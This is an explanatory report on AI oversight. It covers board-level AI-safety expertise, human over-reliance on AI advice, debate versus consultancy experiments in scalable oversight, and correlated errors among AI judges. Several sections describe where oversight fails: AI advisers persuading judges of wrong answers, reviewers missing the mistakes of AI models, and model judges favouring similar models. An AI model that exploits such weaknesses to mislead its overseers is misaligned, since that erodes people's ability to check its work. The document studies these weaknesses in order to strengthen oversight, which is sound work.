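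This gives directors more reason to want a specialist, because they can't look up the answer, but less reason to trust one completely. Philosophers who take a moderate view of deference accept it when a layperson is clueless and the expert is known to be highly reliable. Most directors meet the first condition on AI safety, but the second is hard to establish for any expert, because catastrophes are rare and nobody has a long record of predicting them correctly.

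A release decision also requires judging whether a risk is acceptable, and the specialist has no special authority on that question. The specialist may estimate that a model has a 1 percent chance of helping someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people the attack could hurt, how much good the model would do and what the company owes to people who never agreed to the risk. A general and a lawyer can judge this as well as a computer scientist can. They would defer too much if they accepted the specialist's recommendation to release without asking for the estimate behind it.

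### Compared with what?

The case for appointing a lone specialist is strongest when the alternative is a board with none. Managers choose what to present and know far more than the directors. If no director can tell a thorough safety test from a superficial one, the board is already deferring to managers, who usually want to release the model. In a 2023 survey that Shapira and Nili cite, a third of directors said their board lacked the expertise to oversee even cybersecurity. Adding one independent director who can recognise a weak answer is a large improvement for a board without that expertise.

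The case against a single AI-safety director is strongest when the other directors also know a lot. For example, a committee would lose something valuable if a former head of Cyber Command stopped asking about stolen models because a famous alignment researcher seemed satisfied. The community banks whose boards had many bankers got into trouble mainly in unfamiliar conditions, and an AI company faces them with each new generation of models.

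A lone specialist who becomes too close to management would be worse still. The other directors would take the specialist's approval as an independent check, and the company could cite it to reassure regulators and staff. Shapira and Nili call this kind of practice "board washing". One search consultant told them that filling a gap in cybersecurity expertise is sometimes "more for show than actual substance".

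These dangers are mostly reasons to appoint more than one specialist and keep the other directors involved, not to go without one. They would outweigh the benefits only if the specialist knew little more than managers had already told the board, or if the other directors gave up so much of their own work that they missed problems the specialist couldn't see. Either could happen, but neither seems likely to be the usual result at a company where most directors couldn't have evaluated the models anyway.

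There appear to be no public minutes, records of votes or studies that show how the boards of OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet discuss AI safety. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether his committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The public learned of the two formal requests for delay only when he later testified in court.

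## Do human reviewers check less when an AI advises them?

Reviewers who see an AI's verdict tend to catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. In the main experiment on groups, people who decided together accepted wrong advice more often than people who decided alone. Researchers have mostly recorded reviewers' answers and not their effort, so the evidence that reviewers check less is weaker. Advice can still help on balance, because people who follow it also make fewer mistakes of their own.

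### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

An AI-assisted reviewer is a person who judges work, or an AI system's output, with an AI model's critique, score or recommendation at hand. Accepting the advice when it is wrong is called over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is called under-reliance. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, measure both as rates:

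over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Suppose an engineer at the electric bicycle company reads 100 battery test reports and marks each one as sound or flawed, with advice from an AI model that marks 80 of them correctly. The table shows how many reports are marked correctly under each arrangement.

| Who decides | The AI is right (80 reports) | The AI is wrong (20 reports) | All 100 reports |
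|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Engineer with the AI's advice | 74 | 4 | 78 |
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The engineer accepts 16 of the AI's 20 wrong verdicts, an over-reliance rate of 80 percent, and rejects 6 of its 80 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 7.5 percent.

The 80 percent exaggerates the harm, because she would have got 10 of those 20 reports wrong without advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how much less accurate people are with advice than without it when the AI is wrong. The engineer's accuracy falls from 50 to 20 percent, a loss of 30 points. This comes closer to measuring over-deference, because it counts only the correct judgments that the advice displaced.

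Researchers also compare how well the person does with the AI's advice to how well the better of the two does alone. With advice, the engineer gets 78 reports right, more than the 70 she gets right alone but fewer than the AI's 80, so the company would do slightly better to accept every AI verdict. If she kept her ten corrections and accepted the AI's verdict on everything else, she would get 90 right, but she would need to know which of the AI's verdicts were wrong.

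None of these figures measures how carefully the engineer checked the reports. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without adequate checking. If she reads a report twice and finds the AI's mistaken argument convincing, she has relied on the AI too much, but she hasn't checked less. To distinguish overreliance from reduced checking, an observer would have to record how long she spent on each report and which pages she opened.

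### Which kind of help misleads people?

Jain's team at Google DeepMind studied people who check whether AI-written sentences are true. The team took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, and used careful human ratings as the answer key. They also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. It produced 50 answers for each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable answers that agreed with that verdict.

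The AI judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly. Individual people without it were right 75.1 percent of the time, and a majority vote of several people was right 80.6 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the AI was right only 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for the human majority. Giving those 280 sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

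The researchers then tested whether the AI could also help people with the sentences it found hard. They ran ten experiments with about 72 people in each, one without help and nine with different kinds of help. The table compares the main kinds of help with no help on the 280 hard sentences.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
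| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |

People relied too much on the AI when its verdict came with its reasoning or its confidence. Those who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86 percent of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71 percent for people without help. They had no such advantage when the AI was wrong. Seeing only the verdict did no statistically significant harm, but accuracy was slightly lower, so this isn't good evidence that showing only the verdict is safe.

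Quoted evidence worked best, raising accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people scored 64.0 percent with the quotations and 61.5 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. A person can use a quotation to reach a different conclusion from the AI's. Similarly, a chemist could help her committee more by passing round the relevant page than by announcing that the battery is safe.

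Accuracy reached 91.3 percent when the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of people assisted with evidence decided the rest. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, the same arrangement reached 90.3 percent with experienced people who had no AI help.

That later round also showed that help can become harmful. People who know more can lose more by following a mediocre adviser, and individuals working alone now got 82.7 percent of all the sentences right, up from 75.1 percent. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the hard sentences, and the full package of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced people's odds of a right answer by about 27 percent.

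### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. They did better than people alone where people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger.

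Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. AI agents searched for studies and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, a typical person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

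In the 2024 results, this shortfall appeared where the AI was stronger than the person, which suggests that people in many experiments deferred too little rather than too much. A person who always copied a better AI would do as well as the AI. The person does worse only by rejecting correct advice or by harming the result in some other way, such as taking extra time where speed counts.

The averages also combine experiments with very different results. The few studies that tested the AI alone may be unusual, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated work.

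In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. This can be consistent with the fact-checking study, despite the apparent conflict, because an explanation makes both right and wrong advice more persuasive. When most of the advice is right, explanations raise average performance, even if people miss more of the AI's mistakes.

More recent experiments have tested the same idea on tasks that involve supervising AI. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used 1,886 questions, including some about whether an AI was deceiving someone. On 191 questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was unsure, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy on the questions held back for testing rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the AI's 37.7 percent.

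Nearly all of this improvement came from people adopting right answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's suggestions were correct and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when they weren't. So this help didn't make people measurably better or worse at resisting the AI's mistakes. Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into parts and asking people to answer the parts the AI was unsure about. This helped with reading long texts but not with detecting deception, perhaps because the parts were about the subject of a conversation rather than the AI's honesty in it.

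### Three reviewers with the same adviser

Advice can make a panel less accurate even when it makes each member more accurate. Suppose three reviewers are each right 70 percent of the time and make independent mistakes. Their majority is right 78 percent of the time. If all three instead always follow the advice of an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, each reviewer gains 5 points, but the panel loses about 3 because its members now all make the same mistakes. A researcher who tested the reviewers one at a time would see only their individual gains and conclude that the AI helped.

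Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied panels of this kind in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. They used the most common answer among three people as the panel's answer. The three never talked to each other, so any change in how often they agreed came from the questions and the help they received.

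Panels without help were right 62.5 percent of the time, and Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, was right 65.3 percent of the time. The two often erred on different questions. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, panels without help were right 36.7 percent of the time, but panels that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, were right only 20.6 percent of the time. On the questions Sonnet got right, panels that saw its answers were 7.3 percentage points more accurate than panels without help.

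Out of every 1,000 questions, the panels with help lost about 56 corrections, meaning right answers where Sonnet was wrong, and gained about 48 right answers where Sonnet was right. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 percent, but that figure alone doesn't show that they lost more than two fifths of their corrections. In a second arrangement, Google's Gemini split each question into parts and filled in most of the answers. Those panels lost about 53 corrections per 1,000 questions and gained about 73 right answers elsewhere, so they did slightly better overall.

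Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the panel is for. If the AI's verdict would be final without the panel, the panel is useful only where it corrects the AI, and both kinds of help made it worse at that. Panels caught 89.7 percent of unsafe detailed plans without help, 81.2 percent with Sonnet's candidate answers and 84.9 percent with Gemini's parts.

Simple obedience probably doesn't explain the whole loss. People saw Sonnet's three answers in random order, without its confidence, so they didn't know which one it ranked first. Yet on a test about lying models, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time. The wrong answer may have seemed plausible to them for the same reasons the AI ranked it first. Shi and colleagues also found that taking much longer didn't consistently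 make people more accurate.

The researchers caution that their comparisons don't establish that the help caused the changes. Sonnet and Gemini also couldn't search the web when they gave advice, but the versions used as the standard for comparison could on two of the eight question sets. On one of those two, panels with Sonnet's answers did 26.3 points worse than panels without help. Part of the apparent damage may therefore come from giving people a weaker adviser than the version they were compared with.

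### Do groups resist wrong advice better than individuals?

Chiang and colleagues compared groups with individuals. They asked 326 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several American states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone. The others formed 92 groups of two or three, talked in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

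| Measure | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 53% | 68% |
| Right advice rejected | 37% | 24% |
| Decisions that were right | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the algorithm more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. The effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The algorithm was right on only 56.7 percent of the profiles in the pool, so following it more closely could hardly have changed the groups' accuracy. The same tendency would have improved their decisions if the algorithm had been more accurate and worsened them if it had been less accurate.

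Voting alone can't easily explain why groups accepted more wrong advice. If three people each accept it 53 percent of the time and decide independently, a majority of them accepts it about 54 percent of the time, far below the groups' 68 percent. The discussion or the need to agree seems to have made groups more likely to accept the algorithm's advice.

The chat logs suggest how the algorithm influenced the groups. Some groups opened by stating its prediction, which made it the starting point for everyone else. Others cited it to support an opinion they already held. When members couldn't convince each other, some followed the algorithm, and one member wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Disagreement between members is a sign that the case needs another look, even if following the algorithm is a convenient way to end the argument.

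Groups had some advantages over individuals. They were more confident when they correctly rejected the algorithm's prediction. Their accuracy was nearly the same for Black and white defendants, while individuals were 14 points less accurate for Black defendants. Groups whose members had more varied ways of judging defendants followed the algorithm less but weren't more accurate.

The experiment had no groups without an algorithm, so it can't show how many of the groups' decisions the algorithm changed. The participants were untrained strangers who earned 40 cents for each correct prediction. A committee of experts might argue longer before letting an algorithm break a tie, but an overworked committee might not.

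An AI that contributes facts can affect a group differently. In *It Depends on the Timing* (2023), each team member had only some of the information needed for a decision, and a chatbot supplied critical facts either early or late in the discussion. Teams that got the facts early made better decisions, and the researchers think the chatbot may have encouraged members to share more of what they knew. The battery committee could use such a chatbot to mention the factory move if the head of purchasing didn't.

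### Judges, social workers and peer reviewers

Experienced professionals don't always follow an algorithm's advice closely. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in which a judge saw a risk score before some bail decisions but not others. The score didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made them less accurate, so this judge had good reason not to hand over the decision. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, finds that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, so judges can't be deferring to them much.

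But a language model can give reasons for its advice, while a risk score is only a number. Over-reliance in the fact-checking study was highest when a verdict came with reasons or a confidence level.

Teams at work may also use algorithms well. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in child protection where teams made decisions with an algorithm's help, and the tool was a success. The researchers think deciding in teams may have contributed, but they couldn't compare teams with individuals.

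In conference peer review, a panel of several researchers usually reviews each paper, and an organiser makes the decision using their reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, an AI conference with 11,603 submissions. An AI gave feedback on more than 20,000 reviews to make them more informative. Reviewers received the feedback about an hour after submitting a first version, and only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see it. Reviewers knew the feedback came from an AI and could ignore it.

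In this trial, reviewers had already formed a view of the paper before the AI checked their work. That limits the danger of deference, though a reviewer could still soften a sound criticism because the AI called it vague. The risk is greater if reviewers ask a model to write the review or suggest a score before they have read the paper. If all three reviewers of a paper ask the same model, they may make correlated errors, meaning mistakes on the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The organiser might become more confident after seeing three matching reviews that all reflect one model's opinion.

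### How good is the AI at this particular task?

How much a reviewer should defer to an AI depends mainly on whether it is right more often than she is. Suppose she is right 70 percent of the time, the AI is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right about 89 percent of the time. If she regularly overrules it, she will sometimes catch an error but will mostly replace right answers with wrong ones. As in the voting models, an adviser must be more accurate to justify deference by every member of a panel than by a single reviewer.

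AI models can still be poor judges in fields where they are otherwise impressive. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Experienced safety researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores clearly differed and on which the researchers were confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers.

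On those figures, a reviewer who disagrees with the model is right about 69 percent of the time if the two make errors independently, and a reviewer who always deferred to the model would lose 17 points of accuracy. Baig and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

These scores are uncertain by about 10 points either way, because the test has so few pairs. A commenter on *TASTE* at the web forum LessWrong also doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The answer key contains experts' preferences, not the results of the research, so a model that disagreed with the experts could occasionally be right.

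The human figure also comes from cases chosen because people felt sure about them. In the wider set of proposals, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53 percent of the time before discussion. Agreement rose to 68 percent when Baig and colleagues let them talk and kept only their most confident judgments. A funding panel that followed one human expert on a typical proposal might therefore not do much better than one that followed the model.

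Reviewers could more easily decide when to defer if a model were reliably less confident when it was wrong. In the fact-checking study, confidence was a good enough guide to make people and AI together more accurate than either alone. But Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone by using confidence to choose between the human and AI answers. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of models, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than relying on the human or the AI, whichever was more accurate. In their study, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73 percent of the time. A reviewer who checked only the answers Sonnet was unsure about would still miss many of its mistakes.

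## Are two AI advisers who disagree safer than one?

Two AI advisers who argue for opposite answers are usually safer than one, as long as they know something the judge doesn't. Human judges have mostly been more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, but AI judges have benefited less consistently. Agreement among several AI models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. Models that discuss a question with each other can defer too little to an expert as well as too much.

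### How do consultancy and debate work?

Researchers in scalable oversight compare two ways of advising a judge who knows less than the advisers: consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer, and debate, in which two advisers argue for opposing answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested both in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), mostly with experienced student debaters standing in for future AI systems.

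Each session was about a science-fiction story that the advisers could read and the judge could not. The judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. A debate had four steps:

1. The judge read the question and gave a probability for each answer.
2. The debaters, each defending an answer picked at random, wrote opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge commented or asked questions, and the debaters replied in turn.
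4. After each round, the judge updated the probabilities and either stopped or asked for another round.

Debaters could write up to 750 characters at a time, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software highlighted real quotations, so the judge knew that at least the quotations were genuine. A consultancy worked much the same way, except that the single adviser had twice as much space and a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer.

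The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the share of sessions in which the judge ends up favouring the right answer. Michael and colleagues also gave judges a score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who is 80 percent sure of an answer after two extra rounds scores −0.42 if that answer is right and −2.42 if it is wrong. A judge who gives both answers 50 percent without asking for another round scores −1. Because the formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily, judges score best on average by reporting their honest probabilities.

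### The committee as a consultancy

When the battery committee hears only from its chemist, the arrangement is a consultancy. She decides which test results to mention. Her colleagues can ask questions, but they have to guess what she might have left out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is often in the same position.

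Debate can bring out evidence that one adviser omits, but only if at least one of the advisers has it. The committee could turn the meeting into a debate by asking another chemist to read the same tests and argue for delay. He would have a reason to mention any worrying result that the first chemist had passed over. But he wouldn't know about the factory move unless the head of purchasing told him.

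The comparison makes relying on one expert look more dangerous than it is, because few committees have an expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

### Debates about a hidden story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment in which AI models did all the advising. The table shows how often judges were right in each study.

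| Who advised whom | Judge without advice | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People advised people (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 advised people (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo advised people (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo advised AI judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never got the key evidence out of the consultant. In a debate, an opponent can bring out that evidence, but some judges didn't give the opponent enough time. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in human debates came after a single round.

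Debate made no clear difference to judges' accuracy when the adviser was GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. GPT-4 rarely misled judges, who were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer in a consultancy, and this left little room for an opponent to help. Michael and colleagues also added the consultancies and the AI advisers partway through the project, and the group of participants changed during that time, which may have affected the comparison.

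Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive. AI judges then became more accurate in debates, where the adviser defending the right answer gained more, but less accurate in consultancies. If an expert is often wrong, a committee may therefore be worse off when that expert is more persuasive, unless someone equally persuasive argues the other side. People who only read a finished debate were as accurate as people who could question the debaters.

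These results depend on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such quotations, an adviser defending the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge could not check it.

### What if the judge can see everything?

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI models as both advisers and judges on nine kinds of task, with 128 questions each. Three of the tasks again hid a text from the judge. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge had the same information as the advisers. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks.

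When the text was hidden, most judges did better with a debate than without any advice, but they did better still if they could read the text themselves. On the tasks with nothing hidden, moderately weak judges gained little or nothing from a debate. The weakest judge did worse with a debate than alone, and so did a judge that was the same model as the debaters.

Kenton and colleagues also examined a form of consultancy closer to a real committee, in which the adviser argues for the answer it considers right. The adviser chose correctly 71 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the task type. Judges found it about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When the adviser faced an opponent, judges noticed many more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its right answers.

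The value of that trade depends on how often the adviser is right. Suppose a judge who hears only one adviser always follows it, while a judge who hears a debate accepts 90 percent of the adviser's right answers and rejects 60 percent of its wrong ones. Debate then raises the judge's accuracy from 70 to 81 percent if the adviser is right 70 percent of the time, but lowers it from 95 to 88.5 percent if the adviser is right 95 percent of the time. When the adviser is right more than about 86 percent of the time, the judge does better to defer, even though a debate would expose some errors.

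### Do newer debates still help?

Committee members often have a reason to favour one answer from the start, unlike the judges in the story experiments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19 with judges who already held beliefs about the subject. Human judges were right 70.1 percent of the time after a debate, and AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time.

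Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of them began with a false general belief about their topic. Participants chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Most knew little about the topics, so the model could tell them a lot they didn't know, even though no text was hidden from them.

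Among people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among those in the consultancy group, who heard from a single adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, while their confidence increased. This is some evidence for debate, but the debate group started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may be luck. It also ended less than 8 points above guessing.

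AI judges had mixed results. When Carro and colleagues gave them no starting beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The researchers suggest that most of these judges had already learned the facts in training, so the debates gave them little new information and some reasons to abandon right answers. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

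For a committee, this means a second adviser is most useful on subjects the members know little about. A debate about whether the supplier is reliable might only confuse the head of purchasing, who already knows.

### Three judges with the same blind spot

Debate also works only if at least one adviser can detect the mistake. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, both debaters were copies of the same model. If a model doesn't detect that a battery test is flawed, neither copy will mention the flaw, whichever side it defends.

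The same problem affects panels of AI judges. If three judges are each right with probability p and make independent mistakes, their majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, and the company gains no accuracy from the second and third judges. The table also covers the case where the three are all right or all wrong together on half of the questions and independent on the rest.

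| Judges' mistakes | Majority is right | Verdict is right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 98.5% |
| Shared on half of the questions | 84.8% | 86.3% |
| Fully shared | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Shared mistakes reduce the value of a unanimous verdict most. A committee that sees three matching opinions may feel almost certain when it should be only 80 or 86 percent sure.

### How alike are the models' mistakes?

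Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so researchers have to separate shared mistakes from shared competence. If two models are each right 90 percent of the time and err independently, they will be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions. If the actual figure is 91 percent, they have half of the agreement that is possible beyond chance:

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

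Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to include whether two models choose the same wrong answer and how much probability they give each option. They applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing models of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

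The researchers also asked nine models to mark answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. One version of Qwen, a Chinese model family, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right, compared with 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent. A judge is less likely to notice an adviser's mistake if it would have made the same one.

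Goel and colleagues found correlations in multiple-choice tests and didn't establish what makes models alike. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models' errors were substantially correlated, and that the correlation was stronger among more accurate models. This held for 349 models from the public leaderboard that Goel and colleagues had used, and for 71 models in a separate collection of test results.

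Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the most common answer among 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges like these would never raise that number above 2.6.

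The panel of nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94 percent of the time. The best single model scored 71.8 percent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, although nine independent judges who agreed would almost never be wrong. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a few of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

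Mixing different models seems to help, but not enough. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

How often two AI advisers make the same error can depend on whether they are forced to choose. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested models on comparing job applicants. When leading models had to pick someone and two of them erred, they made the same error more than 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When models could decline to choose, their errors matched less often than chance would predict.

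### Do AI models defer too much to each other?

In the study by Pappu and colleagues, AI teams deferred too little to their expert members. In one exercise, teams of four small models ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a yacht fire, and one member had been given the US Coast Guard's reasoning. Even teams that knew which member was the expert made errors 59 percent larger than the expert did alone. In two other ranking exercises, teams did better when members deferred to the expert and worse when they proposed a compromise. Larger teams fell further behind their expert.

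The shortfall of 6.3 to 41.1 percent on standard benchmarks is less serious than it sounds because it compares each team with a perfect selector, which gives the right answer whenever any member has it. Teams given no information about expertise did slightly worse than the best single model on four tests and clearly worse on one. Teams told which member was strongest on each question beat the best single model on four of the five tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, these teams scored 36 percent and the best single model 29 percent. However, a real team would rarely know which member was strongest on each question.

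Other experiments found that models defer too readily to authority labels. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) presented one agent as an authority, and later agents consistently dropped plans that met the required standards in favour of the authority's. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that labelling a group "expert" influenced models more than the group's structure did. According to *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), authority labels draw models towards an answer whether it is right or wrong.

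A dissenter without a credential can even make others more likely to follow a wrong majority. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models went along with a wrong majority 13.3 percent of the time when nobody had a credential, and 23.5 percent of the time when the majority had a safety credential. The figure rose to 35.8 percent when one other agent without the credential gave the right answer. If people behaved the same way, the head of purchasing might make his colleagues trust the chemist more by disagreeing with her.

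These results may differ partly because of how firmly the expert holds its position. In Pappu and colleagues' ranking exercises, teams did worse when their expert accommodated the others. *Belief in Authority* (2026) found that agents in an authoritative role tended to hold their position, while agents playing ordinary members of the public readily agreed with others. Rankings also allow compromise, unlike a choice between two answers.

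The experiments with labels show that models give weight to a title without evidence that its holder deserves it. This is a good policy only if whoever assigns the titles chooses well.

Models can also defer to a majority when nobody has a title. Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges a false belief, showed them a debate and let them discuss it in panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54 and 5 percent, and discussion lowered the panels' accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. When consensus wasn't required, minority judges gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one.

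Discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from different models, which improved from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. In these panels, minority judges with a wrong answer changed their answers 28 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for those with a right answer. The researchers also told each judge in the mixed panels to play a different kind of person, so the improvement may have come from the different roles instead of the different models.

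## Which procedures keep the other members judging for themselves?

Simultaneous voting has the best evidence from real committees. After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped its expert advisers from seeing each other's votes, the advisers discussed a wider range of points, were unanimous less often and seem to have made better recommendations. Support for the other procedures comes mostly from theory and small experiments, and some make it harder for members to learn from the expert.

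### Voting at the same time

The FDA asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult decisions about new drugs and medical devices. A committee usually meets for a day, discusses the evidence and votes on questions such as whether a drug is safe enough. Until 2007, members voted aloud one after another and gave their reasons as they went, so the last members to vote already knew most of the result.

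On 1 August 2007, FDA advisory committees began voting all at once, usually with electronic buttons. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) advises chairs to ask for every member's views before the vote, allow no discussion during it, and read out each member's name and vote afterwards. Members can still explain their votes, but only after everyone has voted.

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate how often members had herded, meaning that they followed earlier votes against their own assessment. About half of the members were willing to herd, and about 9 percent of the votes cast in turn were actual herding. The second figure is much lower, probably because earlier votes often agreed with a member's own view or were too mixed to change it.

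Herding can be sensible. A heart specialist may be right to defer to three kidney specialists on a question about kidney damage. But the next member to vote may then count four opinions against the drug when there are only three.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examines transcripts of 563 FDA committee meetings from 1999 to 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from 45 to 26 percent after the change, or to 32 percent after adjusting for other differences between the meetings. False unanimity could do damage because the FDA follows about 97 percent of unanimous recommendations, compared with 82 percent of majority ones.

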